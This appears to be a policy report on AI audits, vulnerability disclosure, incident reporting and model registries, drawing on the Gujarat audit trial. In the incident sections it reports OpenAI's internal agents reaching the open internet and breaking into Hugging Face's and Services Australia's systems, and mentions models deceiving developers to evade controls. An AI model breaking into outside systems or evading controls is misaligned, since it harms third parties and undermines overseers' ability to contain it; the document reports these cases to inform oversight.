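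State law could demand more than a voluntary accord because it can impose duties and penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California's SB 53 leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. It notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). A legal duty to have an audit still leaves open who picks the auditor, which was the weak point in Gujarat.

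California's AB 1405 sets out a public registry in which AI auditors would enrol, and a way for people to report misconduct. Buyers could look up an auditor, but enrolment alone would not show that its work was good. Another California bill, SB 813, would in its 2025 form have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits. A developer that failed could still have released its model, but without that protection. Because developers could choose which body to approach, the bodies would have had a reason to compete on leniency as well as skill.

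In September 2026, Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such an evaluator could watch a decision being made instead of reconstructing it months later from documents. If the virus-writing model failed a test and managers changed the pass mark the next day, the evaluator would have a good chance of noticing.

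But a pledge does not make evaluators independent. Unless a contract or law prevents it, the company can decide whom to admit, what they may see and publish, and when they must leave. The evaluators would also spend every day with the people they were judging. Some researchers think it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It would help if another organisation employed the evaluators, moved them between companies and had a right to publish their findings.

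### When the audited company pays

Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier developers would, almost by definition, also depend on a few large clients. If six companies bought audits of roughly equal value, an auditor that lost one client would lose a sixth of the market.

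The pressure doesn't come only from fees. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to see an unreleased model, and may hesitate to publish something that would lead the developer to deny it access to the next one. A non-profit auditor is therefore not automatically independent.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving to or from a job at a developer. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, but this rule doesn't cover the two lower levels, which are the closest to practical use.

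### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited each plant three times a year to measure its air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

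On paper, this system had many of the protections that people now suggest for AI. The regulator certified auditors and rechecked their qualifications every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and by all accounts the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring the pollution properly cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

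The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
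- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also took repeat readings at some of the other plants, without warning their auditors, to see how accurate ordinary reports were. Auditors reported that 7% of those plants were over the legal limit for fine particles in smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to be legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

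Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better auditors.

The new rules also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

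This is because the regulator was much more likely to punish plants that were far over the limit. It threatened to close the plant or had its utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports made plants clean up mainly when they expected the regulator to punish them.

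Duflo and colleagues could not test the four changes separately, and they suspect that some would fail alone. Even if a central fund paid the auditors, they would gain from a reputation for leniency as long as plants could choose among them. Higher fees without repeat readings would mostly have been extra profit for the auditors. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, because auditors' readings under the new rules jumped when the bonus began. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually learn to collude.

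### How the AI arrangements compare

The table compares the Gujarat reforms with the accord and with the 2026 auditing plan.

| In Gujarat | White House accord, as announced | Brundage and colleagues' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Each company hires its own | Independently selected teams, but only at AAL-4 |
| A central fund paid | None announced | Payment from someone other than the company, from AAL-3 |
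| The fee was fixed and covered the work | None announced | Standard contract terms |
| A second team repeated some measurements | None announced | An oversight body could inspect the audit, from AAL-3 |
| Accurate auditors earned more | None announced | Pressure to be rigorous from regulation, liability and the market |
| A regulator punished the worst results | No enforcement announced | Regulators would see the full report in some cases |

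The accord resembles the old Gujarat system more than the reformed one, and it lacks even the old system's legal penalties. A registry like the one in AB 1405 would add something like Gujarat's certification of auditors, which did not prevent false reports. The pledges to host embedded evaluators do not by themselves include any of the Gujarat changes. Gujarat's 29% rate of false reports may not carry over to AI audits, because frontier developers are famous companies under close scrutiny and a well-known auditor has a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may matter more in a market with few auditors, but add that recent American history shows it is not enough without regulatory oversight.

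Most of the Gujarat changes would be easy to adapt. The six companies could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could appoint auditors and pay them from it. Learning how a frontier developer works takes longer than learning how to inspect a factory, so an auditor might stay for two or three years before moving to another company. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors.

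Repeat checks would need more adjustment. If a Gujarat auditor falsified readings at ten plants, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the auditor had an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping every check. An AI auditor with one client would have an 80% chance. With six audits a year, a 20% rate would mean only about one repeat check a year across the industry. An AI scheme should therefore repeat part of every audit. A second team could rerun a random selection of the tests on the same stored version of the model, which, unlike a factory's smoke, would not have changed since the first audit.

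### Are there enough auditors and standards?

Some people doubt that there are enough qualified auditors or settled standards. President Trump told reporters after the accord that it is "very hard" for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Brundage and colleagues agree that standards are at an early stage and that nobody yet does frontier AI auditing as they define it. Most outside evaluators have had no more access than an ordinary user. A good audit team also needs people who understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and many of those people could work for the developers instead. If every large company has to hire an auditor by the same deadline, some will hire whoever is available.

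The reply is that auditors will not train, and standards will not develop, until someone wants to buy audits. Demand shows early signs of having this effect. By early November 2026 the accounting firm EY had published advice for company boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). This shows that a large firm sees a market, though not that it has the skills to test a model for sabotage. The evidence from Gujarat is better. When the researchers offered auditors steady work at a fair price, more volunteered in both years than the researchers could use.

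But Gujarat's old system also had plenty of demand for audits. The law required thousands of measurements a year, and a market grew up to supply them at prices below the cost of taking them. Plants wanted the cheapest report that would satisfy the regulator, and auditors supplied it. More demand produces more of whatever kind of audit buyers value. If developers only need to show that they have hired an auditor, the result may be a large, professional-looking industry whose auditors don't look hard for problems.

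The reply is therefore right only if some of the demand for audits comes from people who would lose money or authority by relying on a false report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, and that insurers use audits to set prices. They also want an accreditation system and a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States. Ziosi likewise expects California to need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

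The shortage of standards is a good reason to begin with narrow claims. Even without a general theory of AI safety, an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether customers are using the tested model, and whether anyone overruled the release procedure. A second team can check the same facts and get the same answers, which makes poor auditing visible. Judgements about a company's safety culture are harder to repeat, so it would be unwise to let a release depend on them yet.

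The companies in the accord can afford the audits. One AAL-2 audit for each of the six would cost at least $6 million at the estimated price, and repeating a third of the work might add $2 million. The total is less than the $10 million a year that the US government's testing centre receives. The number of qualified auditors is likely to be a tighter limit than money, which is another reason for the companies to share a pool of auditors instead of competing for them.

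## How can developers warn one another about dangerous capabilities?

Auditors report to the company whose model they tested. If they find a trick that defeats the model's safeguards, developers of competing models also need to hear about it, because the same trick may work on theirs. Computer security has had channels for such warnings since 1988, and AI developers have begun to copy them. These channels suit warnings about flaws in safeguards fairly well, but not warnings that a model has gained a dangerous capability. Warnings can also come late. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the computers of two other organisations. OpenAI notified one after about ten days and the other after almost three months.

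### How researchers report a software flaw

The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public after an agreed delay. For example, a researcher who discovers that a hospital booking program lets anyone read patients' records without a password would tell the program's developers before telling the public.

1. She reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the program, with enough detail for its engineers to repeat what she did.
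2. The engineers confirm the flaw and work out which versions of the program have it.
3. She and the company agree on an embargo, a period in which neither will mention the flaw in public.
4. The company writes a fix, tests it and sends it to the hospitals.
5. Both publish an account of the flaw, so that any hospital that has not installed the fix knows it must.

The embargo needs a set end date, or the company could put off the fix indefinitely. If the company ignores the researcher, she can go to a coordinating centre. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first trying to reach the company, whether or not a fix exists.

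A centre is most useful when many products share a flaw. If 40 companies use the same faulty component and one repairs it early, attackers can compare the old and new versions to learn how to attack the other 39. The centre finds a contact at each company, brings them into one confidential discussion and sets a single publication date. Carnegie Mellon's platform for these discussions is called VINCE. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses it as its main disclosure tool, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

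Everyone involved also needs to know they are discussing the same flaw. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has assigned numbers to publicly known flaws. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a bug in open-source software that left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack in 2021. A hospital could look for that number in its supplier's notes and in government warnings, instead of guessing whether differently worded descriptions referred to the same bug.

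### A worldwide service with one payer

Organisations around the world rely on CVE numbers, but the US government pays for the programme through a contract between CISA and MITRE, the non-profit that runs it. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the money would run out the next day. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) describes how CISA extended the contract late that night, after a day of alarm across the industry. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the $57.8 million contract had an option for 11 more months and that CISA would not say what would happen after that.

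Funding for the CVE programme is now more secure. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract in March 2026, and the programme apparently became a protected line in CISA's budget, according to unnamed sources in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, 2026). However, *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* (ChannelNews) reported that even the programme's own board could not see the terms. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal to write CISA's role in the programme into law.

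CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the programme published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by 18 September, partly because AI models now find flaws. These figures come from SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). CISA's new framework would measure the programme by the quality of its records, the speed of its decisions and the range of organisations taking part.

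The 2025 crisis was about funding, not how well the service worked. Users who had built their own systems around the service had about a day's notice that a single customer might stop paying for it. A protected budget line makes an accidental lapse less likely, but it would not help if the government decided it no longer wanted the programme.

An AI warning service would be less likely to lose all its funding if it had several funders. If three funders each had an independent 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year would be 0.1%. The chance of losing at least one would be 27%, so the service would still need reserves or a budget it could cut quickly.

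### Sharing within an industry

Companies in one industry often face the same attackers, so many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). A bank that notices a new kind of attack sends the details to its industry's centre, which can remove the bank's name and warn the other members. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) reports that eight American communications companies have founded a new centre, with their security chiefs as its board.

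The US government added a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026, as the June executive order required. AI models can find software flaws faster than people can sort them, and several companies scanning the same open-source program will find many of the same bugs. Gold Eagle collects the reports, removes duplicates, checks that the flaws are real and passes them on through VINCE. Its participants include developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House would not name them.

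All of this concerns flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. If a developer discovered that its own model could help people make weapons, Gold Eagle would be the wrong place to report it.

### Flaws in AI models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending coordinated disclosure to flaws in general-purpose AI models. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules when testing. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would then pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

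A jailbreak often works on several companies' models. A researcher who finds one could send a single report to a coordinating centre, which would ask each developer to test it. The developers could then strengthen their filters before she published the jailbreak.

Confirming the flaw is harder than for software because a model does not respond the same way every time. If a jailbreak works on 3% of attempts, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.97^20). The developer might then close the report, even though an attacker could keep trying. A good report would therefore give the exact model version, the number of attempts and the number that worked.

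### Why a dangerous capability is harder to report

Now suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide a beginner through a step in making a dangerous pathogen that used to take years of training. Nothing in the model is broken, and the same knowledge may help people develop vaccines. This is the conflation problem from the first section.

A developer that finds a dangerous capability can filter requests to its own service, but it has no patch to send to other developers. Companies that train similar models may soon have the same problem. Some of the best defences may lie outside AI. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more strictly.

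Without a patch, an embargo has no obvious end date. A channel could set a review date, for example after 60 days, when the recipients would decide whether to keep the warning private, share it more widely or publish it. The warning could also list partial defences, such as a filter that other developers can install or a type of DNA order to watch for.

The warning can also do harm by giving someone the idea, the attention hazard described earlier. But silence can do harm too. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that public concern about voice cloning might be needed to make telephone companies stop callers from faking their numbers.

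The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a warning, a warning sent to six companies has an 11% chance of leaking, and one sent to 50 organisations has a 64% chance. It therefore makes sense to give each group only the information it can use. Other developers could receive the test questions that revealed the capability, DNA suppliers could receive a list of suspicious orders, and the public could learn only the general type of risk.

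Competition law is a further difficulty, because competing companies generally may not agree to limit what they sell, and regulators are suspicious when they exchange plans for future products. Suppose one developer tells five rivals that its next model has a dangerous skill, that it will delay the launch until October, and that they should wait too. It has revealed an unreleased product and proposed a joint delay, which might break the law even if everyone's motives are good.

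Developers could reduce this risk by sharing facts about the danger but not prices, launch dates or intentions. They could also send their reports to a neutral organisation that removes the names. Each company would still decide alone whether to release its model, so the unilateralist's curse would remain. But the organisation could tell a developer how many others had found the same capability, which is roughly the number it needs to correct for the curse. Each developer should record its own assessment before reading the others', because one company's mistake could otherwise spread to the rest.

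Legal protection would help more, but it is weakening in the United States. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyberattack for defensive purposes. This exemption probably doesn't cover a warning about the information a model can provide about pathogens. In November 2026, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the act was due to expire the following month.

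The government has also revived a council in which companies that run essential services discuss threats. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the new council, unlike the old one, doesn't protect participants from liability.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading American developers already have a private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange warnings. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

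- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

Members of the Forum may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival may use it to test and improve its own safeguards, but not to make its product more appealing to customers. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. The narrow scope probably helps with both, since companies have less to fear from discussing jailbreaks than from discussing everything they are building.

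A year later, the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. It had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or harmful ends. The Forum says this led to real improvements in safety, but it doesn't give the number of warnings, response times or an example of a warning that changed a release.

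Outsiders can't check these claims. A forum post, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public and that nobody outside knows whether or how the members enforce it. The post still argues that the Forum could be valuable, because companies may be more willing to share sensitive safety research with a few rivals than with everyone.

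The channel's most publicized use also protects the members' business. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models by training new models on the originals' answers. This sharing may well improve security, but companies would have a reason to do it even if they cared nothing about safety. It is therefore weak evidence that they would share a warning that could delay their own products.

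The largest gap is in membership. The six members do not include xAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.AI, which publish some of the most capable open models. If one of these companies discovered a dangerous capability, a warning would not reach other developers through the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and is exploring how to include governments.

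### Warning the government

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a wider channel, an information-sharing centre for AI security. It assigned this to the Department of Homeland Security, the government's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and that the CISA official in charge of cybersecurity did not know when it would be ready. It is unclear whether it has opened since.

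A group based at the Kennedy Space Center has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (AI-ISAC, 2025) places its headquarters at an association of information-sharing organisations, so the name is not evidence that the government's centre exists. Companies have an older route for some warnings. CISA's January 2025 playbook explains how the agency's partners can voluntarily report security incidents and flaws in AI systems, and what the agency will do with the reports (CISA, 2025).

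Voluntary sharing differs from incident reporting, in which a company must tell the authorities about a particular event. California's SB 53 is the main American example of incident reporting. As enacted in 2025, the law gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

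The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises such a risk. Merely learning that a model could cause a disaster does not count as an incident. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. But the law does not require the office to share these summaries with other developers.

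In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues list California's method of sorting incoming reports among the choices that will shape the system for years. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a broad definition of an incident could bury serious reports under trivial ones. It also argues that companies will share less with each other if doing so triggers a duty to report to the state. Its members have an interest in narrow duties, but the second point is fair. A law could address it by basing the duty on the event alone, so that a company must file the same report whether or not it has warned its rivals.

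The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal model that OpenAI had never released. The US government was still discussing national reporting standards in November 2026.

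### Hugging Face: ten days

OpenAI had warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late May 2026, an internal team saw models under test reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signs could have led it to act sooner.

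The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI publicly said on 21 July that its own models were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also confirmed this to Hugging Face that week.

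An industry information-sharing centre could have shortened the delay. Hugging Face could have sent signs of the attack to every large developer as soon as it detected the intrusion, and asked each to check whether its own systems were responsible. The Forum's agreement covers such information, but Hugging Face was not a member. The government's planned centre might have included both companies.

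A private alert would not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI took another five days to identify itself after Hugging Face's public announcement. Members of a centre would also need to promise an answer within a day or two. SB 53 would have made no difference even if it had applied, since OpenAI came forward well within its 15-day limit.

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI could have told other developers about the near miss, which might have led them to check their own tests. But nobody knew then that Hugging Face would be the target, so warning outsiders could not have replaced a decision to stop the test.

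### Medicare: almost three months

The second warning took much longer. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agent reached some files that were not public, but OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out, in order, the documents that a minister released in November, which show where the delays occurred.

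| Stage | Australian dates | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its records | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 | Better monitoring by OpenAI |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | A legal deadline for a first notice |
| The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber agency | 10 to 15 September | 5 | A coordinating centre with a contact on duty |
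| The prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute hear of it | 15 to 19 September | 4 | One government contact who alerts the others |

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese counted 84 days from the breach to the email because he started from 18 June, the date of the breach in US time (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

A warning channel could not have shortened the first stage, because OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to report. Looking for such incidents is expensive. In October, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of its records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

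A deadline would have helped most with the second stage. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. A 15-day limit like California's would have required it to send the warning by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's version of the law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, and a limit that short would have brought the warning forward by 26 days. But neither state's law would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, and a breach that injured nobody would probably have fallen outside California's definition.

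The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set as though a company has already found the cause. This is a good reason to ask for two reports, one that says only what the company knows happened and whom it might affect, and another, weeks later, that explains the cause. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon himself concluded it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

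OpenAI's new rules do not yet set such a deadline. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it has no fixed timetable for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases include those that affect other organisations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face would have been one. The framework therefore sets no deadline for warning the people who most need a prompt warning, although OpenAI says it intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible and told the inquiry that it now notifies affected parties immediately.

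The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

The last two stages were the Australian government's responsibility. OpenAI had emailed an address for tips from the public, which often received hoaxes and was checked by staff once a day. Staff opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, that afternoon and took the website offline half an hour later. If OpenAI had also written to the directorate on 10 September, someone with the authority to act might have seen the warning days earlier.

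The two sides had not agreed on an embargo either. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff read that OpenAI had begun publishing incident reports and asked whether it would announce this incident. The head of security at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Such a promise would have let either side keep the breach secret indefinitely. If they had agreed on a publication date when OpenAI first made contact, the agency would have had time to repair the website without having a veto over publication.

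By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If each warning depends on finding the right email address, some will sit unread in inboxes like the one at Services Australia. A coordinating centre that already had a contact at each organisation could deliver all the warnings the same day.

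## What would a registry of AI models record, and who would use it?

A registry could give a coordinating centre the list of developers and their models that it needs to warn every developer about a danger. Governments already keep registries of companies, medicines, chemicals and nuclear materials. Researchers have proposed registries for AI models, and the European Union, New York and China have each set up some version of one.

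A developer that registers a model informs the government about it and can then release it, even if the entry is alarming. Licensing, by contrast, requires the government's permission. A law can make registration more like licensing by banning unregistered models, but a developer still only has to complete the form truthfully.

### Two proposals

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers register any model about as capable as GPT-4 or better. They would tell a secure government office how large the model was, how they trained it, what data they used and what they knew it could do, but they would not hand over the model or the data. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

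Registration could still turn into licensing in one way under this proposal. The office could remove a model from the registry if its developer's disclosures were deceptive or inadequate, and nobody could then legally use it. An official who disliked a model might block it by calling its disclosures inadequate. Publishing the requirements for a complete entry and providing a right of appeal would make that harder.

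McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out a fuller design, with Hadfield as one of the co-authors. A developer would register a model before giving the public access, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Any one of four conditions would trigger registration:

- at least 10^26 computing operations in training;
- at least 10^14 tokens (words or parts of words, in a language model) of training data;
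- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the model specialises in a high-risk field such as biology or hacking, or has been shown to make dangerous work there easier.

McKernon and colleagues propose registering models at release because earlier entries would be less reliable and many experimental models never reach the public. They acknowledge that a model can do harm before release, and think governments should eventually look at models during development. The internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face would not have been registered under this proposal.

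The proposal would also spare developers a full form for every update. A developer could group related models into a family and file a full entry only when a new version exceeds the family's most capable model by 20% in size, computing power or data. For smaller changes, it would report only the new version's name. Small increases could still add up, however. If the office compared each version with the one just before it, ten successive increases of 19% would make a model nearly six times as large (1.19^10) without a new full entry. The office should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full entry.

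A more recent proposal from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation would have companies also disclose how AI helps them develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This could help officials judge how soon a developer's next model might arrive.

### What governments have started

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more operations than a set threshold, which the website Tech Jacks Solutions gives as 10^25. As the first step in the EU's system, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the deadline can arrive before the model is finished.

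Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can then argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, or act on a warning from its scientific panel. It must publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets, but it is unclear whether the list has appeared yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that developers of all general-purpose models, including less capable ones, must keep certain documentation and publish a summary of their training content.

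New York will register developers instead of models. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register by that date. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the duty applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. That total of operations includes any later training the company does to modify the model.

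Under the registration section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company must give its names, addresses and main owners, plus three people officials can contact. Registration doesn't cover what the company's models can do. Developers must give the state that information separately, in a public report on each new model and quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the state office will also publish its own observations about model safety every year.

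Under the same section, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. Unlike a licensing law, the section gives the office no power to refuse a complete statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

China's registry is older, with rules announced in 2021 and expanded over the next two years. It covers algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion or mobilise people. McKernon and colleagues report that developers must file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of publication, and that the registry's main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion. The separate filing for generative AI services is closer to a licence, because regulators review a service before it opens to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 such filings completed by the end of 2024, 238 of them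 from that year.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Registry | What triggers an entry | When | What it records | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues' proposal | Size, and capability near or above GPT-4's | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Size, training methods, data, known capabilities | Government |
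| McKernon and colleagues' proposal | Any of four conditions | Before public release, with updates twice a year | The same, plus openness, security, tests and monitoring | Government; the public can check that a model is registered |
| EU notification | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Evidence that the model meets it | The Commission; the public will see a list of models |
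| New York | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | The developer's identity, owners and contacts | State office; the public will see a list of developers |
| China's algorithm registry | Generating content, or power to influence opinion | Within ten days of publication | Provider, field of use, self-assessment | Regulator; basic details are public |

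### An entry for an invented model

Suppose a company called Larkfield is about to release a model called Heron 2. Under McKernon and colleagues' plan, the model's registry entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield Ltd, with an emergency telephone number |
| Model | Heron 2, second version in the Heron family |
| Release | Programming interface only, from 1 March 2027 |
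| Training | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| Size | 1.5 trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active at a time |
| Data | 4 × 10^13 tokens of text, images and genetic sequences |
| Tests | Completed 14 of 40 simulated break-ins; no biology tests |
| Security | 30 employees can access the weights |
| Monitoring | Filters block requests for attack software; staff review alerts daily |

In April, a second company, Osier, plans to publish the weights of a model that completed 15 of the same 40 break-ins. Osier argues that its release adds little because Heron 2 can already do almost as much. An official can check this in the registry. Heron 2 is available only through an interface, where Larkfield can block abuse, and the best registered open model completed six break-ins. Osier's release would therefore let anyone use a model this capable without supervision for the first time.

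Because entries are dated, the official could also compare every new model with what was available on 1 January 2027. This would give all developers the same fixed baseline, which no single developer can make its competitors use. The comparison would work only if companies ran the same tests, but McKernon and colleagues don't require any particular test because they consider the methods too immature. Larkfield and Osier could therefore report scores that can't be compared. Requiring even one shared test of hacking ability would make the registry much more useful for release decisions.

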